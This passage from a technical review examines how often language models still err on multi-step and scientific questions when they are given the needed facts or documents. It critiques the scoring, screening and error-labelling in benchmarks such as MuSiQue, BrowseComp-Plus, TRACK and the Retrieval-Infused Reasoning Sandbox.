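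MuSiQue was the same group's attempt to build questions without these shortcuts. Trivedi and colleagues start with a calculation. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, it gets all $k$ steps right with probability $p^k$. If it can also guess the answer to the last step with probability $r$ without doing the earlier ones, $r$ stays the same however many steps there are. With $p$ at 0.9 and $r$ at 0.7, doing the steps succeeds more often than the shortcut for two steps (0.81) and three (0.73), but less often for four (0.66). Adding steps to a question therefore makes it a worse test of reasoning unless the shortcut is very unreliable.

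The researchers took single-step questions from five existing datasets and joined two when the answer to the first appeared in the second. They then filtered the pairs with models trained for the purpose. They kept a pair only if the models did badly on the first question without its paragraph, and on the second with the name that linked it to the first blanked out. Only 26.5% of the second questions passed their test. For distractors, the researchers used paragraphs that other questions had relied on, so that the right ones wouldn't stand out. A model restricted to one paragraph scored about 30 points lower on the resulting dataset than on earlier benchmarks.

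The filters missed some shortcuts. When the researchers repeated the check using models trained on the finished dataset, 79% of the second questions would have passed, so about a fifth still allowed a shortcut. The filters also relied on Longformer, a 2020 model with far less factual knowledge than current ones, so a question it couldn't answer without the paragraph may be easy for a current model to answer from memory.

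### Three levels of help on the same questions

Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, gave nine models 2,417 MuSiQue questions with their paragraphs, including distractors, and compared three levels of help. In Setting A, the models also got the sub-questions and their answers, and only had to say which steps depended on which. In Setting B, they got the sub-questions but had to answer them, cite the right paragraphs and work out the dependencies. In Setting C, they also had to come up with the steps.

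In Setting A, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, had an F1 of 0.994 for dependencies, where 1 means that it found every link and added no false ones. In Setting B, its F1 for sub-answers was 0.697. GPT-5, OpenAI's model from the same year, scored 0.986 and 0.468. Liu and colleagues conclude that connecting steps and answering them are separate abilities.

That may be right, but part of the gap comes from the scoring. The score for sub-answers measures how many words they share with the answer key. If the key is "Belfast" and the model writes "Billy Giles died in Belfast", the answer is correct but scores only 0.33, because four of its five words aren't in the key. Most of the prompts in the second half of the study ask for short answers, but the prompt for Setting B doesn't, so models that tend to write full sentences would lose points.

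The study's error counts support this explanation. Liu and colleagues automatically sorted the outputs into categories such as "evidence only" and "answer and evidence". The last column below shows the total for the categories that involve a wrong answer.

| Model | Dependencies (A) | Sub-answers, word overlap (B) | Outputs with a wrong answer (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.994 | 0.697 | 32% |
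| GPT-5 | 0.986 | 0.468 | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.899 | 0.625 | 46% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.985 | 0.419 | 49% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.963 | 0.465 | 52% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.809 | 0.504 | 61% |

GPT-5 scores much worse than Llama-3.1-70B, an older model from Meta, on word overlap, but slightly better on the error categories. The difference between the two measures is clearer in Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Word overlap falls as the models get larger, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that answering doesn't improve with size. But the share of outputs with a wrong answer also falls, so the larger models were probably giving more correct answers in more words.

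By a rough estimate, GPT-5 lost at least 0.10 of its average score on answers that the error categories treat as correct. If every answer had scored zero in the 43% of outputs with a wrong answer, and every answer in the other outputs had scored 1, the average would have been 0.57. The actual average was 0.468. The true loss is probably a good deal larger, since an output with one wrong answer will often have some right ones too. Scoring doesn't explain everything, though, because even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 by either measure, has at least one in about a third of its outputs when the sub-questions are in the prompt.

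Results in Setting A also depended on the prompt's example of the output format. In the original example, nothing led to the final question. Qwen3-8B copied this pattern, and 47% of its outputs left steps disconnected. With an example that included the link, only 1.3% did. A tester who tried only the first prompt might have concluded that the model couldn't connect steps.

In Setting C, several models failed most often by using too few steps. Llama-3.1-70B recovered 92% of the expected steps on two-step questions and 59% on four-step ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered 97% and 92%. These percentages depend heavily on how similar a model's sub-question must be to the official one to count as a match. Averaged over all nine models, recovery was 84% at the threshold Liu and colleagues chose and 50% at a stricter one. A model may also have found a valid route that the benchmark's makers didn't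 think of.

In a separate experiment with Llama-3.1-70B, supplying the sub-questions didn't raise the number of right final answers, which it should have done if planning the steps were the main difficulty. The model got 57% of final answers exactly right when it reasoned in its own way, 55% with the sub-questions, and 56% with the sub-questions and their dependencies. It got 46% when it had to answer immediately with no steps. However, the prompts with sub-questions allowed only a brief answer to each, so having less room to reason may have offset any benefit from the plan.

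## Errors that remain when the gold facts are supplied

Some models answer almost every question correctly once they have the right documents. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested search systems on 830 questions that are hard to look up on the web, such as one asking for a person who fits five separate descriptions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 14.58% when it searched a fixed collection of about 100,000 web pages with BM25, a standard keyword search method. It scored 93.49% when the prompt instead contained every document that annotators had marked as evidence.

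Part of the gap arises because the search tool showed only the first 512 tokens of each result, not because the model failed to find the documents. GPT-4.1 scored 35.42% with a better search method and 43.61% when it could also open whole documents.

The remaining 6.51% is 54 questions. Annotators reviewed each one, confirmed that the documents were enough to answer it, and attributed the errors to GPT-4.1's reasoning. Their review makes it unlikely that a fact was missing from the documents, but it doesn't show that the model found the facts and used them. Each question has about six evidence documents, and documents in the collection average over 5,000 words, so a typical prompt was probably around 30,000 words long. If the model overlooked one sentence in a prompt of that length, the error would look like bad reasoning. Removing the distractors also probably made the test easier by removing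 most of the rival answers.

Qwen3-32B scored 83.25% on the same test, or about 139 errors. In 50 of these, the documents didn't fit in its context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once. On the 780 questions whose documents did fit, it was right about 89% of the time. The two models were 25 points apart when they had to search with the better method, so most of that gap probably came from how well they searched.

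### Theory questions with the concepts supplied

Residual errors are far more common in *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox*, a benchmark from ByteDance's Seed group and the research community M-A-P. PhD students wrote its questions from theoretical papers published between 2023 and 2025. For each question, they wrote a reference derivation and listed the gold concepts, meaning the definitions, theorems and formulas the derivation uses. They then collected at least one relevant document for each concept, plus distractors.

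| Supplied with the question | Average of 14 models | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.9% | 65.8% | 49.3% |
| Gold concepts | 75.4% | 83.8% | 72.4% |
| Relevant documents | 62.9% | 71.4% | 52.0% |
| Relevant documents and distractors | 51.2% | 71.1% | 40.0% |

Besides the "knowledge loss" of 19.5 points, the benchmark defines two other losses. Retrieval loss is the drop in score when models receive relevant documents instead of gold concepts (12.5 points), and noise-induced loss is the further drop when distractors are added (11.7 points). However, the results use "retrieval loss" for the sum of the two drops, which averages 24.2 points and ranges from about 12 for Gemini 3 Flash to 32 for Claude Opus 4.1. A reader who saw only this larger figure might attribute the loss caused by distractors to poor reading of the relevant documents.

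None of these losses measures the errors that remain when the gold concepts are supplied. The abstract mentions a "reasoning loss", but the paper gives no formula for it. The obvious candidate is the 24.6-point gap between 75.4% and a perfect score, which is about as large as the other two drops combined.

Those 24.6 points may reflect partial credit rather than a count of wrong answers. The paper describes its scores as accuracy, but under its grading prompt, Doubao, a ByteDance model, scores each answer from 0 to 1 for correctness, completeness and quality of reasoning. A right answer with a gap in its derivation could lose a quarter of a point, and an answer with noticeable errors could still earn half a point for the core idea. Partial credit may also help explain why models average 55.9% without the concepts, on questions that a screening model had failed three times.

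### What the remaining errors are

To explain the errors, the researchers sampled 50 wrong answers per condition from each of five models. They then used Doubao to compare the written reasoning in each answer with the reference derivation and assign each error one or two of four labels.

When the gold concepts are supplied, missing concepts and flawed reasoning are about equally common among the remaining errors. The average model has 9.2 labels for a missing core concept, 8.4 for a flaw in the reasoning process, about 4 for a misused concept and 0.4 for a numerical or formal slip. With the question alone, the first two counts are also close, at 39.4 and 38.8. These counts don't really support the paper's conclusion that the errors left with the gold concepts are mostly procedural, meaning that the model has the right concepts but carries out the steps badly.

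The label totals are also too low. Fifty errors should have at least 50 labels, but the average model has about 22 in the gold-concept condition. Either Doubao left more than half of the errors unlabelled or the sample was smaller than the paper states.

A concept supplied in the prompt can still be labeled missing, because the label describes the model's reasoning. That would be a failure to use a supplied fact rather than an inference error. By Doubao's count, the five models used about 69% of the gold concepts when given the list and 28% when given only the question. But they still scored 55% with only the question, which would be surprising if every concept were necessary. Some questions can probably be answered without all the listed concepts, or a model may use a concept without naming it.

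One published case shows how hard the error labels are to apply. DeepSeek-V3.1 was asked how many equations a certain method in algebraic geometry produces for three given permutations (reorderings of the numbers 1 to 4). The gold concepts describe how to set up the equations but don't give a formula for counting them. The model counted the places in each permutation where a number is followed by a smaller one, added up the counts and answered 4, but the answer key gives 7. The accompanying analysis attributes the error to "lack of core concepts", although the concepts were in the prompt. It seems more likely that the model couldn't turn the description of the construction into a calculation, and so made up a simpler rule.

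### How much of the error comes from the test itself

The screening of questions adds to the residual error, because it normally requires mixed results in three attempts with the gold concepts. If the screening model's chance of success on a question is $p$, the chance that the question passes is

$$1 - p^3 - (1-p)^3 = 3p(1-p)$$

This is 75% when $p$ is 0.5, 14% when $p$ is 0.95, and zero when the model always succeeds.

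Suppose the annotators start with 80 questions where $p$ is 0.95 and 20 where it is 0.5. The screening model's residual error rate on all 100 is 14%. The filter keeps about 11 of the easier questions and 15 of the harder ones. On those, the residual error rate is 31%, more than twice as high, even though the model's reasoning hasn't changed.

The effect should be smaller for the 14 tested models, since most of them aren't screening models. But questions that one model gets right only sometimes tend to be hard for others too, so the 24.6 points probably overstate how often these models would fail on theory questions in general. The filter also removes questions that the screening model never solved, which lowers the figure, though some of those questions probably have a wrong answer key.

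When a question was too easy, annotators could also edit it, including by removing concepts from the list. If they removed a needed concept, the resulting errors would come from a missing fact. To prevent this, they were supposed to make sure the list included everything the reference derivation uses.

The document conditions have a different problem, because the benchmark cuts any text longer than 30,000 characters to its first and last 15,000 to help models that can't take in a full set of documents. A 60,000-character paper would lose its middle half, which often contains the main derivation.

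How much this truncation inflates the loss from distractors depends on whether the benchmark cuts each file separately or joins the files first. If it cuts them separately, a relevant paper loses the same passage with or without distractors. The cut then makes the 12.5-point drop from concepts to documents look larger, but has little effect on the 11.7-point loss from distractors. If it joins the files first, adding distractors pushes more of the relevant text past the cutoff, which inflates the 11.7-point loss too.

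The first reading is more likely. The marker that replaces the missing text labels it an "observation", a common term for the result of a tool call, and the models used a tool to open one file at a time. In one published case, Gemini 3 Pro reported that a derivation in Section III of a physics paper "was truncated" but quoted an equation from Section IV of the same file. It then gave a wrong answer, which the researchers attribute to its ignoring a condition in the question. The case doesn't show whether the missing text would have helped.

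All but two of the 14 models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, score lower with the full set of documents than with no documents. The paper interprets this as a failure to switch from reasoning from memory to using the documents. But the instructions also differ, since a model given documents has to choose which files to open and is told not to guess. Those differences can't fully explain the drop, because when the same instructions come with only relevant files, all 14 models score higher than with no documents. The distractors must cause some of the drop, perhaps because models open the wrong files.

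### What people found when they read the errors

In *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data*, Choubey, Peng and colleagues (2025) had people, rather than a model, examine the errors. Their benchmark simulates a software company with 530 employees and about 39,000 records, including chat messages, meeting transcripts and code changes. It has 815 answerable questions that an employee might ask, such as which customer has the most unresolved bugs in a product.

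When models had to search all the records, GPT-4o had the highest average score of the eight tested, 33 out of 100. When the prompt contained only the records supporting each answer, GPT-4o scored 62, the lowest of the eight, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 86, the highest. The search scores alone would have been a very misleading measure of how well these models reason from evidence.

Even with the right records, Gemini scored zero on 71 questions and DeepSeek-R1 on 108. The researchers read 50 of these failures for each model. The last two columns below scale their counts up to all the zero scores, assuming the 50 are typical.

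| Type of failure | Gemini, of 50 | DeepSeek-R1, of 50 | Gemini, of 71 | DeepSeek-R1, of 108 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | 2 | 15 | 3 | 32 |
| Incorrect reasoning | 32 | 24 | 45 | 52 |
| Incomplete use of the records | 16 | 11 | 23 | 24 |

DeepSeek-R1 fails completely on about 50% more questions than Gemini, but most of the difference comes from questions it didn't answer. On some of these it used its whole output allowance on reasoning, and on others it replied that the records weren't sufficient. Gemini reasoned incorrectly on an estimated 5.6% of all questions, and DeepSeek-R1 on 6.4%. These estimates leave out answers that earned partial credit, so the true rates are higher.

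Most of the reasoning errors concerned a product's previous release. Both models tended to assume that people discussing documents from the earlier release had worked on it, when a different team had. The right method was to look for people with a direct role, such as the author of the requirements document. The models' assumption is a wrong conclusion from supplied facts, so it fits the definition of an inference error. But it may partly reflect a missing rule about what counts as having worked on a release, which a new employee might not know either.

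The models often used only some of the records when a question involved counting. To find the customer with the most active bugs, a model has to collect every reported bug, remove those that engineers have fixed, and put back any that customers have reported again. Both models counted only the reopened bugs and left out those that had never been fixed. This error is hard to classify from the answer alone, because the models may have missed the other records, or read them and misinterpreted "active".

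### Science questions with facts from another model

The studies above used facts or documents that people had checked or that came with the simulated data. In *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead used facts from a stronger model. They had DeepSeek-R1 work through science questions, extracted the general facts from its reasoning, and put those facts in the prompts of smaller models. In a sample of 100 reasoning texts, they found no extracted facts that gave away the answer.

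On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 35% unaided and 47% with DeepSeek-R1's facts. Facts from Qwen's own reasoning made no clear difference (34%), so the gain didn't come just from having a list of facts in the prompt. A version of the model with extra training on worked solutions in mathematics and science went from 41% to 54%.

The two models still answered 53% and 46% of the questions wrong, and some of their correct answers were guesses. GPQA questions have four options, so by the earlier formula for guessing, the models used the facts and reasoned correctly on only about 30% and 39% of questions.

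The facts came from DeepSeek-R1 and weren't gold facts. On questions DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, its facts could have been false or irrelevant, which would add to the remaining errors. But the facts it chose also hint at how to solve the problem, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this could make a question easier even for a model that already knew them.

The comparison between models is more useful than the error rates, because both models had facts from the same source. Training on mathematics alone raised Qwen's GPQA score with the supplied facts from 47% to 54%, which suggests that it became better at using facts or drawing conclusions from them. Its score on the biology benchmark LabBench stayed at 41% after the same training, so the improvement may not apply to every kind of question.

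The mathematics training also seems to have helped with recall. The original and trained models did about equally well when asked about facts from the trained model's reasoning (72% and 73% on the GPQA facts). But giving the original model those facts instead of facts from its own reasoning raised its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, from 59% to 64%. The original model could apparently recall many of the relevant facts when asked, but didn't use them in its own reasoning.

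The same researchers combined parts of ten science benchmarks into a set called SciReas, then selected 1,260 questions, called SciReas-Pro, that are meant to need difficult reasoning even when the model has the knowledge. They kept a question if either of two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o4-mini, got it wrong with a small reasoning allowance and right with a large one. But if longer reasoning also helps a model recall facts, some questions may have been selected because the facts were hard to recall. Human reviewers attributed 90% of the errors in a sample to insufficient reasoning rather than missing knowledge, but they could easily have put a failure to recall a known fact in either category.

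Some questions would also be selected by chance. If each model got a question right half the time at either setting, the question would have a 44% chance of being selected ($1 - 0.75^2$).

### What makes residual errors more common

The remaining errors seem to increase with the number of facts a model has to combine. In *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox*, scores fall as the number of required concepts rises, reportedly even when the prompt lists the concepts. The compounding described earlier would produce this pattern even if no single step were difficult.

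In an extreme case, *MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research questions and selection criteria from published meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, and asked for reports naming the articles to include. The 86 meta-analyses in the test averaged 19.5 matching articles each. GPT-5.4 listed 48.4% of the right articles when given 200 search results that contained 92% of them, and 48.0% when the prompt contained only the right articles.

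The prompt set no limit on the number of articles, so GPT-5.4 could have listed them all, but eight of its reports listed none. However, it received only titles, years and abstracts, and Xie and colleagues note that some selection decisions require the full text. Some omissions could therefore have been reasonable, and this result is better evidence that models leave items out of long lists than that they draw wrong conclusions. In BrowseComp-Plus, by contrast, each question has a single short answer, which appears in about three documents.

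Errors also depend on the kind of content supplied. A model can use a fact such as a place of death directly in the next step, but it has to apply a theorem or method to the case at hand, which DeepSeek-V3.1 failed to do with the permutations. In *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox*, questions that ask for a formula gained the most from gold concepts, perhaps because models struggle to extract a procedure from a paper. If so, we can expect models to have more trouble with documents, but the gain doesn't measure how often they fail on these questions once they have the concepts.

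The evidence on derivation depth has the same limitation. In the benchmark's results, longer derivations usually widen the gap between the gold-concept and document conditions, which mainly shows that documents become harder to use. Longer derivations probably also need more concepts, so the effects of depth and the number of facts are hard to separate. A fairer comparison would hold the number of facts fixed and vary only the number of steps.

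Supplying too little text can also cause errors, because a message such as "let's go with the second option" may mean little without the messages before it. *Memory Depth and Reconstructed Context Width* (Andreev, 2026) tested xAI's Grok 4.3 on 89 questions about long group conversations. The model scored 69.7% when it saw only the messages marked as evidence and 74.2% when it saw the entire archive of about 70,000 tokens. The difference is only four questions and could easily be chance, but a model's score with gold evidence isn't necessarily the highest it can reach.

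Andreev tested the same questions in 22 conditions, with different amounts and selections of text. Grok got 27 questions wrong when given only the marked messages. It got 15 of these wrong in every condition and answered the other 12 correctly at least once. Some of those correct answers could be lucky guesses, since many of the benchmark's questions are multiple-choice. A tester who had run only the gold-evidence condition could not have distinguished these 12 questions from the other 15.

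## Checking whether the supplied facts were used

A residual error is an inference error only if the model used the facts in the prompt. A tester can check this by asking the model to repeat the facts, asking about each step separately, or reading the model's written reasoning. Any of these checks can mislead, so it helps to use more than one.

### Asking for the fact or the step

If a model still answers "Asia" to the Nairobi question with both gold facts in the prompt, the quickest check is to ask it to repeat the sentence about Nairobi. If it can't, it probably didn't use the sentence in its answer. But a correct repetition shows only that the model can find the sentence when asked. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that, with essay text inserted between the evidence and the question, models such as Llama-3.1-8B could retrieve all the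 evidence accurately and still fail a problem that they solved when the prompt was short.

It's best to ask the model about a supplied fact after it has answered the main question, in a separate conversation with the same prompt. Asking first draws attention to the fact and puts a copy of it next to the question, which may prevent the error under study.

The tester can also ask "Which country is Nairobi the capital of?" and "Which continent is Kenya in?", with both facts still in the prompt. A wrong reply to either question suggests that the original error came from that step rather than from combining the two facts.

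Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, ran this check on two-step questions from HotpotQA. One asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The answer to the first sub-question is Shirley Temple, and the answer to the second is her post as chief of protocol. Google's Gemma-3-27B had both gold documents in its prompt. With everything in English, for 86% of the two-step questions it got wrong, it also failed at least one of the sub-questions when asked that one alone, and for the other 14% it answered both correctly. Some of the sub-question failures may be due to wording, since imprecise answers were among the most common errors on the two-step questions.

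A model that answers a two-step question correctly may still fail the individual steps. In English, Gemma failed at least one sub-question for 12% of the two-step questions it got right. When the questions were in Chinese and the documents were in a mix of languages, it failed only the first sub-question for 33% of the two-step questions it got right. Gemma probably didn't get these answers from one document alone, because the researchers had removed questions that the models could answer with a document missing. But it often replied to Chinese questions in the wrong language, so in some of the failures it may have named the right person in the wrong script.

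Meng and colleagues tested whether Gemma was using the first document in such cases by deleting pieces of the text and measuring how much the probability of the right answer changed. The first document accounted for at least a third of the total effect. Its share was usually higher when Gemma had failed the first sub-question than when it had answered everything correctly. Gemma seems to have relied on the first document even though it didn't name Shirley Temple when asked.

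*REALHOP* (2026) uses a simpler form of the same idea, which needs only the model's answers. It runs each question with the full text and again with specified evidence removed. It also adds new facts to the text, such as "Evan Hale's son, Liam Hale, wrote Winter Letters", so the model is less likely to fill the gap from memory when one is removed. A tester could also delete evidence to examine residual errors. If the model still answers "Asia" after the sentence about Kenya is removed, it probably wasn't using that sentence. If the answer changes, the sentence had some effect, but the model could have misread it.

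### Looking for each fact in the written reasoning

A more detailed check is to look in the model's written reasoning for every fact the question needs. Feng and colleagues score reasoning this way in TRACK, a benchmark they presented at the computational linguistics conference EACL in March 2026. GPT-5-mini labels each needed fact as implied by the reasoning, contradicted by it, or neither. The reasoning passes only if it implies every needed fact.

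This check can be wrong because written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. A model can copy out a fact and then ignore it. It can also use a fact without writing it down, as in the Dallas example.

TRACK's prompts also encourage models to copy the supplied facts. When a prompt includes facts, its sample answer begins by repeating the supplied fact, whereas the closed-book sample has none to repeat. Models that imitate the samples will therefore tend to get higher reasoning scores with the facts than without them, even if they don't use the facts any better.

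When several facts are missing from the reasoning, the first missing fact is the most informative. In the question about the birthplace of the UK prime minister's spouse, a model that treats Rishi Sunak as still in office will reason about his wife and her birthplace, so the facts about Keir Starmer's wife will be missing too, although the model made only one mistake.

If the first fact missing from the model's reasoning was in the prompt, the model apparently failed to use it. If the tester left the fact out because the model could already recall it, the model failed to recall it this time. This assumes there is only one way to reach the answer, but in mathematics, a different valid method can skip an expected step. A model that misreads the question can also go wrong before using any of the facts.

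### How TRACK selects and supplies facts

TRACK has 1,500 problems, 500 of each of three kinds. The first kind combines two to six facts from Wikidata, a public database. The second kind is coding problems from BigCodeBench, with facts that describe how to call functions from software libraries. The third kind is mathematics problems from PRM800K, with facts that are rules or steps from the worked solution.

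Before testing a model on the full problems, Feng and colleagues ask it about each fact ten times. They count a fact as known if the correct answer is at least as common as any single wrong answer. They group all correct answers together, however the model words them, but group wrong answers only if their text is identical. In mathematics, where the replies are whole sentences, a fact would therefore count as known even if the model gave one correct reply and nine differently worded wrong ones. Such cases seem to be unusual, because the models answered correctly nearly every time for most known facts.

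The researchers then put only the unknown facts in the prompt. Unlike in the gold-fact condition, the model still has to recall the known facts while solving the problem, so a wrong answer can come from failed recall.

The answer and the reasoning are scored separately, and a joint score counts responses that pass both. Each cell below shows the closed-book percentage, then the percentage with the unknown facts in the prompt.

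| Problems and model | Right answer | All facts in reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata, Qwen3-1.7B | 17.1 → 90.9 | 4.5 → 87.2 | 4.5 → 83.6 |
| Wikidata, Llama-3.2 11B | 32.6 → 34.0 | 12.9 → 13.2 | 12.5 → 13.1 |
| Wikidata, GPT-4.1-mini | 49.8 → 93.7 | 22.6 → 71.5 | 22.9 → 70.8 |
| Code, Qwen3-1.7B | 24.3 → 26.3 | 54.4 → 59.6 | 17.4 → 18.3 |
| Code, GPT-4.1-mini | 48.0 → 49.2 | 71.9 → 72.7 | 35.9 → 36.8 |
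| Mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B | 58.6 → 57.6 | 64.0 → 66.8 | 48.3 → 49.2 |
| Mathematics, GPT-4.1-mini | 94.0 → 98.7 | 80.9 → 87.2 | 79.3 → 86.4 |

GPT-4.1-mini's closed-book joint score on Wikidata is slightly higher than its reasoning score, which should be impossible, so differences of a few tenths of a point don't mean much.

### Right answers and complete reasoning

The rise from 4.5% to 83.6% for Qwen3-1.7B shows that even a very small model can benefit from supplied facts. It is weaker evidence that the model can reason from them. The last fact in each Wikidata chain contains the final answer, so if the model didn't know that fact, the prompt includes the answer. A model could score well by repeating the facts and ending with the last one's answer.

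For the same reason, the Wikidata scores can't reveal many inference errors. Reasoning that includes every fact also includes the answer, so to make an inference error the model would have to state the right answer and then give a different one. With the facts supplied, GPT-4.1-mini got 6.3% of the questions wrong, but only about 0.7% of its responses combined complete reasoning with a wrong answer. Some of the mathematics facts also include the answer. For example, one problem asks for the result of a subtraction in base 9, and the last fact gives it.

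Code is a better test because knowing how to call a function doesn't reveal how to write the program. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons at length before answering, included all the facts in 77.0% of its programs, but only 40.6% of all its programs both included them and passed. So 47% of the programs with every function call right still failed, and these made up about 70% of all failures. About a third of the programs that missed a fact passed anyway.

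These failures are the best candidates for inference errors in TRACK, but they could have other causes. The facts cover only the function calls, and a program can also fail because it mishandles an unusual input or returns its result in the wrong format. The researchers had trouble setting up the environments to run the programs, so GPT-5-mini judged whether they would pass their tests, and some of the failures may be its mistakes.

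The judge may also have made mistakes about the function calls. Its instructions include a sample program that supposedly uses an invalid option, "datatype", but the program as printed uses "dtype", which is valid. This example could lead the judge to reject correct calls.

A model can also reason correctly and still fail the reasoning score if it leaves out a listed fact that the problem doesn't require. Two AI judges checked 50 problems of each kind and found that every listed fact was necessary in 88% of them, so this could happen in the other 12%.

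### Whether supplied facts make models worse

Feng and colleagues report that supplying facts can worsen performance compared with supplying none, but their results for facts placed in the prompt don't really support this. Seven models were tested on all three kinds of problem, which gives 21 comparisons with the closed-book condition. Answer accuracy rose in 15 and fell by at most 2.2 points in the other six. Each fall is smaller than the margin of error on either score. A paired test might detect smaller differences, but the paper gives only a separate margin of error for each score.

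These averages include problems for which the model knew every fact and so got none in the prompt. GPT-4.1-mini did not know at least one fact in only 119 of the 500 coding problems. On those, its accuracy was 51.3% closed-book and 51.7% with the facts. Across all the models, the largest drop in accuracy on problems with an unknown fact was 4.4 points, for Llama-3.2 11B in code. Each of those scores had a margin of error of about 6 points.

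Scores fell more when the researchers also let the Qwen3 models think for longer. Qwen3-8B solved 39.7% of the coding problems closed-book and 40.6% with the facts, but 32.1% with the facts and longer thinking. The longer thinking probably caused this fall, since the facts alone didn't lower the score. One possible cause is that the limit of 8,192 tokens per response cut off some answers. The researchers don't report closed-book results with longer thinking for these models, which would have separated the effect of the thinking from that of the facts.

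With longer thinking, Qwen3-1.7B's answer accuracy in mathematics rose from 58.6% to 75.6%, but its joint score fell from 48.3% to 7.1%. The share of responses that included all the facts fell from 64.0% to 19.3%.

These numbers also imply that the model was right about 37% of the time when its reasoning contained every fact and 85% when it didn't. Using the facts is unlikely to have made the model so much less accurate. The judge may have seen only a short final explanation when the model finished thinking, but the long thinking text when the model ran out of tokens before answering. Feng and colleagues don't say whether the judge received the thinking text.

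Some methods of supplying facts reduced accuracy. MeLLo, which splits a problem into sub-questions and looks up a stored fact for each, lowered Llama-3.2 11B's accuracy in mathematics from 40.4% to 23.4%, and Qwen3-8B's from 85.0% to 65.3%. Both drops are far larger than the margins of error. But MeLLo changes how the model works through the problem as well as the facts it is given, and sub-questions designed for looking up facts may be poorly suited to mathematics.

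### Adding facts from other questions

Feng and colleagues also added the unknown facts from other questions, up to all 500 of the same kind. The extra facts are true, but most are irrelevant to the question. On Wikidata, adding them greatly lowered the joint score for the Qwen3 models.

| Model | Closed-book | Own facts only | Facts from 10 questions | From 100 | From 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
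| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.5 | 83.6 | 59.3 | 46.7 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.7 | 80.5 | 75.5 | 67.0 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.3 | 77.7 | 62.3 | 57.0 | 51.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.9 | 70.8 | 69.8 | 71.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama-3.2 11B | 12.5 | 13.1 | 12.2 | 12.3 | 14.2 |

The 500 Wikidata questions need about 2,000 facts at roughly 12 tokens each, so even a model that knew none of them would have received only about 25,000 tokens. Qwen3-1.7B still lost most of its gain at the longest prompt length, though it scored about five times as high as it did closed-book. A tester who gave it all 500 sets of facts could easily have mistaken a failure to pick out the right facts for a failure of inference. GPT-4.1-mini was unaffected, and o4-mini fell only from 79.6% to 78.2%.

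The paper gives only joint scores for these longer prompts, so some of the decline could come from responses that reached the right answer but left facts out of their written reasoning.

In code and mathematics, extra facts in the prompt mostly made little difference, possibly because few of them could be mistaken for the facts needed. A rule about triangles is no use in a subtraction problem, but Wikidata facts such as "X is married to Y" all look alike.

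Meng and colleagues found something similar when they inserted extra documents between the two gold ones. They used cases in which Gemma had answered the two-step question correctly but failed a sub-question. Documents on a similar topic to the first gold document lowered scores more than unrelated ones did. Reversing the gold documents also lowered scores, so their order can affect whether a model uses them. The distractors that hurt most models in *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* were also on topic.

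Llama-3.2 11B gained almost nothing from its own facts and lost nothing when the prompt included hundreds of others, as we'd expect from a model that ignored the added text completely. This is odd because the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B used the same kind of prompt very effectively. There may have been a problem with the prompt format or the way the researchers ran the model. Asking Llama to repeat a few of the supplied facts would have been an easy way to check.

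### First failures and knock-on errors

To find where the reasoning goes wrong, Feng and colleagues classified each needed fact as present in the reasoning, the first one missing, or missing after an earlier one. Averaged across the models, 7.9% to 14.6% of facts were the first one missing, depending on the kind of problem. Another 7.6% to 32.2% were missing after an earlier one, which the researchers attribute to the first mistake.

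First failures included facts the model already knew as well as facts from the prompt, so some may have been failures of recall.

Calling the later failures "error propagation" assumes that earlier failures caused them, which the counts don't establish. Suppose a problem needs four facts and each is missing 20% of the time, independently of the others. About a quarter of all missing facts would then come after another missing one, even though no failure caused another. If each fact were missing 60% of the time, the share would be about 60%. Averaging results from Llama models that miss most Wikidata facts with results from Qwen3 models that rarely miss any could therefore produce a high rate of apparent error propagation.

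A tester could check for a knock-on error by correcting the first mistake and letting the model continue from there. If the later facts then appear, the first mistake probably caused the rest.

### When the supplied text doesn't contain the fact

A fact can also be missing from the reasoning because it wasn't in the text. Mo and colleagues distinguish two failures in their tests of search on MuSiQue: either the search doesn't find the gold passage (a retrieval failure), or it does, but their judge can't find the needed fact in the retrieved text (an extraction failure). They call the second the "fact-grounding gap".

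The paper classifies 1,962 of 6,401 steps (30.7%) as retrieval failures and 1,749 (27.3%) as extraction failures. Extraction failures therefore make up 47% of deficient steps, and the paper concludes that better search would leave nearly half the deficiencies unsolved.

The 47% share depends heavily on how the researchers count. With the stricter count of 598 extraction failures and 2,661 steps lacking both the gold passage and the fact, it falls to about 18%. The 47% figure is also based on 3,711 deficient steps, about 450 more than the judge found to lack their fact.

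The researchers searched the whole collection for passages containing the answer, and report that in 97.7% of "extraction failures" none of these passages stated the needed fact. If that's right, the facts were missing in these cases, although the term could suggest that the model overlooked them. That would be surprising for a benchmark built from questions paired with their own paragraphs. GPT-4.1 mini both answered the questions and served as the judge, so it might have missed the same facts in both roles, and a different model would be a better judge.

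The distinction between the two failures seems to matter in practice. Searching again and reranking the results raised accuracy by 25.3 points when the gold passage had been missing, but new searches made almost no difference when the system already had it (a fall of 0.5 points).

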